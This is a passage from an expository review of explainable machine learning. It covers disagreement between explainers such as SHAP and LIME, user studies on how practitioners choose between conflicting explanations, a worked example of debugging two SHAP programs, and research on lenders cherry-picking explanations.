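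One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan. A bankruptcy counted towards refusal in the first and against refusal in the second. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation "but not with the latter". But both explanations describe the same prediction, and its soundness doesn't depend on which one the data scientist reads. The interviewee was judging the classifier by how plausible each explanation looked, before finding out which one was faithful.

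Krishna and colleagues recruited the 25 people they interviewed by emailing the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists. People on those lists probably run more explainers than most data scientists, and so have more chances to see them disagree. Of the 25, 21 often met disagreements, which would put the true share of data scientists who do at about 65% to 94% if the sample were random. The interviews are good evidence that disagreement is a familiar problem for specialists at these companies, but they can't show how common it is across the profession or how often it affected a decision.

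### Choosing between two explanations

The survey also had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had already given interviews, so the survey is not an independent check on the interviews.

Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, drawn from 15 pairs that covered every pairing of six explainers. Each pair explained one prediction of the neural network trained on COMPAS and showed the scores of all seven features. Participants were told to assume that the network had correctly predicted a high risk of reoffending. The 125 answers were spread over 15 pairs, so only about eight people judged each pair.

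Krishna and colleagues chose cases where the explanations disagreed strongly, and 68% of the answers described the pair as mostly or completely disagreeing. That figure therefore doesn't estimate how often explainers disagree in ordinary use. (An appendix states that they picked the cases with the highest rank correlation. With seven features and thousands of defendants, that would have produced pairs that nearly matched, so the main text is probably right.)

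Participants who saw any disagreement then chose which explanation they would rely on, or answered "it depends", as they did in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%, presumably counting only the pairs that included each one. Their reasons were mostly of three kinds:

- One explainer was better in itself, because of its theory, its stability or its more recent paper (33%).
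- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data (23%).

An explainer's theory can be a good reason to prefer it. One participant saw no reason to believe the gradient holds except very locally, which is a fair objection if the user wants to know about larger changes. A paper's publication date is a much worse reason, and so is the custom of using other explainers for tables, since gradient explainers work on tables too.

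Intuition is the riskiest basis for choosing an explanation, because practitioners might reject a faithful explanation that shows the network relying on race and accept an unfaithful one that emphasizes prior convictions. However, when gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, at least one participant thought this "could be a sign of a biased underlying data distribution".

The survey gave participants no way to test an explanation, such as by changing a defendant's race and rerunning the network. Some who answered "it depends" wanted to see the final prediction and the feature values. The results therefore partly reflect how people choose between explanations they can't check. "It depends" was also sometimes the best answer. One participant said the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with some baseline individual or a description of the model's local behaviour,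 which is the question Han and colleagues would have told users to settle first.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants about disagreements in their own work. Of the 19 who answered, 14 had encountered disagreements. Seven of the 14 resolved them by personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite explainer or the one with the best documentation. Five had no method, and two proposed using a measure such as faithfulness.

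The paper's headline figure of 86% combines the first two groups, the 12 of 14 people who relied on arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 96%. Some experienced users had no principled method, but it is unknown whether they chose wrongly, because nobody had established which explanations were correct.

### A second model that disagrees

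A conflict might help people if it makes them more careful. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this in *Dissenting Explanations*, but with conflicts between two models instead of two explainers. They define a dissenting explanation as one that explains the prediction of a second model that disagrees with the first. If one classifier refuses an applicant a loan, for example, a dissenting explanation would give the reasons another classifier would have granted it.

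Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. In earlier research, people without help were at most 62% accurate at this task. The main model, a linear classifier, was 87% accurate, and the second, a neural network, 79%. LIME explained both models by highlighting words.

All 178 participants saw the same 20 reviews with the main model's predictions, eight of which were wrong. The two models disagreed on every one of these reviews, so the second model was right on exactly those eight. Reingold and colleagues divided the participants into four groups of about 45:

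- The first group saw only the main model's prediction.
- The second also saw the words that supported it.
- The third saw the same as the second, plus the second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words.
- The fourth saw the main model's prediction with that model's words for and against it.

Overreliance was the share of the eight wrong predictions that a participant accepted. It was significantly lower in the group that saw the second model's argument than in the group that saw only supporting words (p < 0.001). It was also lower than in the group that saw words for and against from a single model (p = 0.009), so the extra information alone doesn't explain the effect. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

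Reingold and colleagues present the unchanged accuracy as reassuring, but it also suggests that people rejected more of the model's right predictions. The main model was right on 12 reviews and wrong on eight. If people's acceptance of its wrong predictions falls by 15 percentage points, their accuracy rises by 6 points, provided they accept as many right ones as before. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, their acceptance of right predictions would have to fall by 10 points. The study could have missed a small rise in accuracy, so it doesn't establish how many right predictions people rejected along with the wrong ones.

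It is also unclear whether the second model's explanation mattered, because the people who saw it also learned that another model had made the opposite prediction. Telling people only about the opposite prediction might have worked just as well, but no group received just that information.

The result doesn't apply when LIME and SHAP conflict about one classifier, because two different explanations of the same prediction can both be right. When two models disagree about whether a review is fake, one must be wrong, so doubt is appropriate. Reingold and colleagues make no general claim, because they tested only one task.

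### Showing several explainers at once

Recent user studies of explanation types often give each participant only one type. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) divided 213 people into groups that saw explanations as visuals, rules or ordinary language. Adding an explanation increased trust in the system, but trust didn't differ significantly between the formats. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value with counterfactuals that give a range. Only the ranges significantly increased people's reliance on the system compared with no explanation, and this effect disappeared when key features were hidden. Neither study required participants to decide between conflicting explanations.

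*XALIGN*, from October 2026, describes an interface that shows such conflicts on one screen. The interface extracts rules from the decision trees of a random forest and displays them with scores from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME. Each row is a feature, divided into cells for ranges of its values. A cell's colour shows the average attribution for cases in that range, and the size of the square on it shows how many rules use the range. Users judge by eye how well the explanations agree.

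In a case study using German Credit, all the explanations associated savings below 100 Deutschmarks with bad credit risk. For other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed, but the rules gave the opposite association. All three attribution methods linked the youngest applicants with higher risk. TreeSHAP and LIME also linked several older groups with lower risk, whereas KernelSHAP scored those groups close to zero.

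Rules and attributions may conflict only because they measure different things, since a rule counts the same whether it affects half the applicants or a handful. The difference between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP is more suspicious, because both compute SHAP scores. It could come from different reference data or too few samples, among other causes. *XALIGN* mentions the methods' differing assumptions as a possible reason for such conflicts but doesn't test this.

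The other case study classified 2,148 weather events by whether ice cloud appeared in a weather model, in observations or in both. Here the three attribution methods showed the same general pattern. An event's lowest altitude appeared in many rules, although its attributions were mostly weak.

Neither case study had a known answer or a planted fault. They show that the display makes disagreements visible, but not that it helps anyone find a faulty explainer or an unsound classifier. They also left out the last step of the proposed workflow, in which users correct the data, the rules or the choice of explainer.

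Three specialists, two in visualisation and one in meteorological data, then tried the interface. All three agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, though the study didn't measure whether it did. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The formal tasks used the weather data, where the attribution methods largely agreed, so the specialists had few conflicts between methods to resolve.

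### Investigating one refusal step by step

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026, gives a protocol for investigating disagreements between explanations. The user first checks the output and feature units, then the masking rules and reference points, and then the sampling error. This order lets the user rule out these causes before concluding that an explainer is at fault.

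Suppose a bank runs two SHAP programs, V and W, on an applicant who scores 0.38 when the average is 0.60. V ranks income first and debt second, while W ranks postcode first. The table shows their scores for the first two steps.

| Stage | Program | Income | Postcode | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | V | −0.80 | −0.35 and −0.25 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| | W | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
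| Same output and features | V | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| | W | −0.35 | −0.50 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Same reference data too | V | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| | W | −0.35 | −0.50 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

At the first step, the bank finds that V explains log-odds and W explains probabilities. V also splits postcode into two columns, one for the area's past defaults and one for its house prices. The bank switches W to log-odds and reruns V with the two columns as a single feature. This classifier adds up separate effects on the log-odds, so the combined feature's score is the sum of the two columns' scores, which might not be true if the classifier had interactions. Both programs now rank income and postcode as the top two features, but in opposite orders.

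Small changes in how a bank represents its data can change the explanations it gets. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that SHAP is sensitive to how features are represented and that LIME is sensitive to its own sampling. A bank that gives one explainer income bands and the other exact amounts has not yet completed the first step.

At the second step, the bank finds that both programs use marginal masking, but V takes its reference values from approved applicants and W takes them from all applicants. Approved applicants earn more on average, which made this applicant's income look worse in V's explanation. After the bank gives V the same reference data as W, the two programs' scores for debt and years in the job match exactly, but their scores for income and postcode are swapped.

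In the third step, the bank runs both programs with ten times as many samples, and no score changes by more than 0.01. V and W now have the same definition and still give different results, so at least one of them is faulty.

The protocol doesn't identify which one. But four features have only 16 combinations of present and absent, so the bank can compute the exact Shapley values, which match V. An engineer then finds that W's code attaches the names of income and postcode to the wrong scores. Checking the sum of the scores would not have caught this, because both sets sum to −1.00.

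With W repaired, both programs give postcode −0.35, so the classifier does use the feature that we have treated as a shortcut. The bank has to decide separately what to do about that.

If V had been a gradient explainer, the bank could not have made the two definitions match. It would have had to stop at the second step and decide which explainer fit its question. The protocol does not check the interaction rule, which V and W share because both compute SHAP scores. A comparison of SHAP with occlusion would need that check.

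The same survey proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which includes the output, the feature units, the reference point, the masking rule, the number of samples and the random seeds. If V and W had come with this information, the bank could have found the causes at the first two steps by reading the two reports.

### Reporting all the explainers

A provider can often get the explanation it wants by choosing the explainer. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe how to do this without changing the model or the data. The provider can switch explainers, adjust the settings of one explainer, or rerun an explainer that uses random sampling until it produces a result the provider likes. If each run has a one-in-five chance of leaving postcode out of the top three features, ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one list without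 it.

If the bank reported the results of every explainer it ran, an auditor could see that postcode came first in one explanation but was missing from the one the applicant received. The auditor could then ask for a direct test of postcode. The report would also show how much the bank's stated reasons depended on its choice of explainer, which a single explanation can't show.

Such a report is useful only if it is complete, which an outsider can't easily verify. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender who tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. Another valid counterfactual changed only her gender. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change the fewest features, so by its own rule it should have given her the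 one about gender.

A lender can also choose the selection rule after seeing the counterfactuals. In another of their examples, the counterfactual with the fewest changes alters the applicant's gender and income. If the lender instead claims to prefer the smallest total distance, the best counterfactual leaves gender unchanged. Both rules are standard, so neither looks suspicious. Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect this kind of selection even with full access to the procedure, because honest explanations already vary so much. An auditor who reproduces the explanation a lender reported can't tell from that whether the lender withheld others.

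They therefore recommend reproducibility, standardisation and limits on the procedure over attempts to detect selection afterwards. For example, the bank could record its explainers, settings, random seeds and selection rule before it explains any refusals, and keep every output. An auditor could then rerun the explainers with the recorded settings and look for missing results. The applicant could still receive the single explanation that the rule selects, because conflicting explanations may be of little use to someone who cannot test them.
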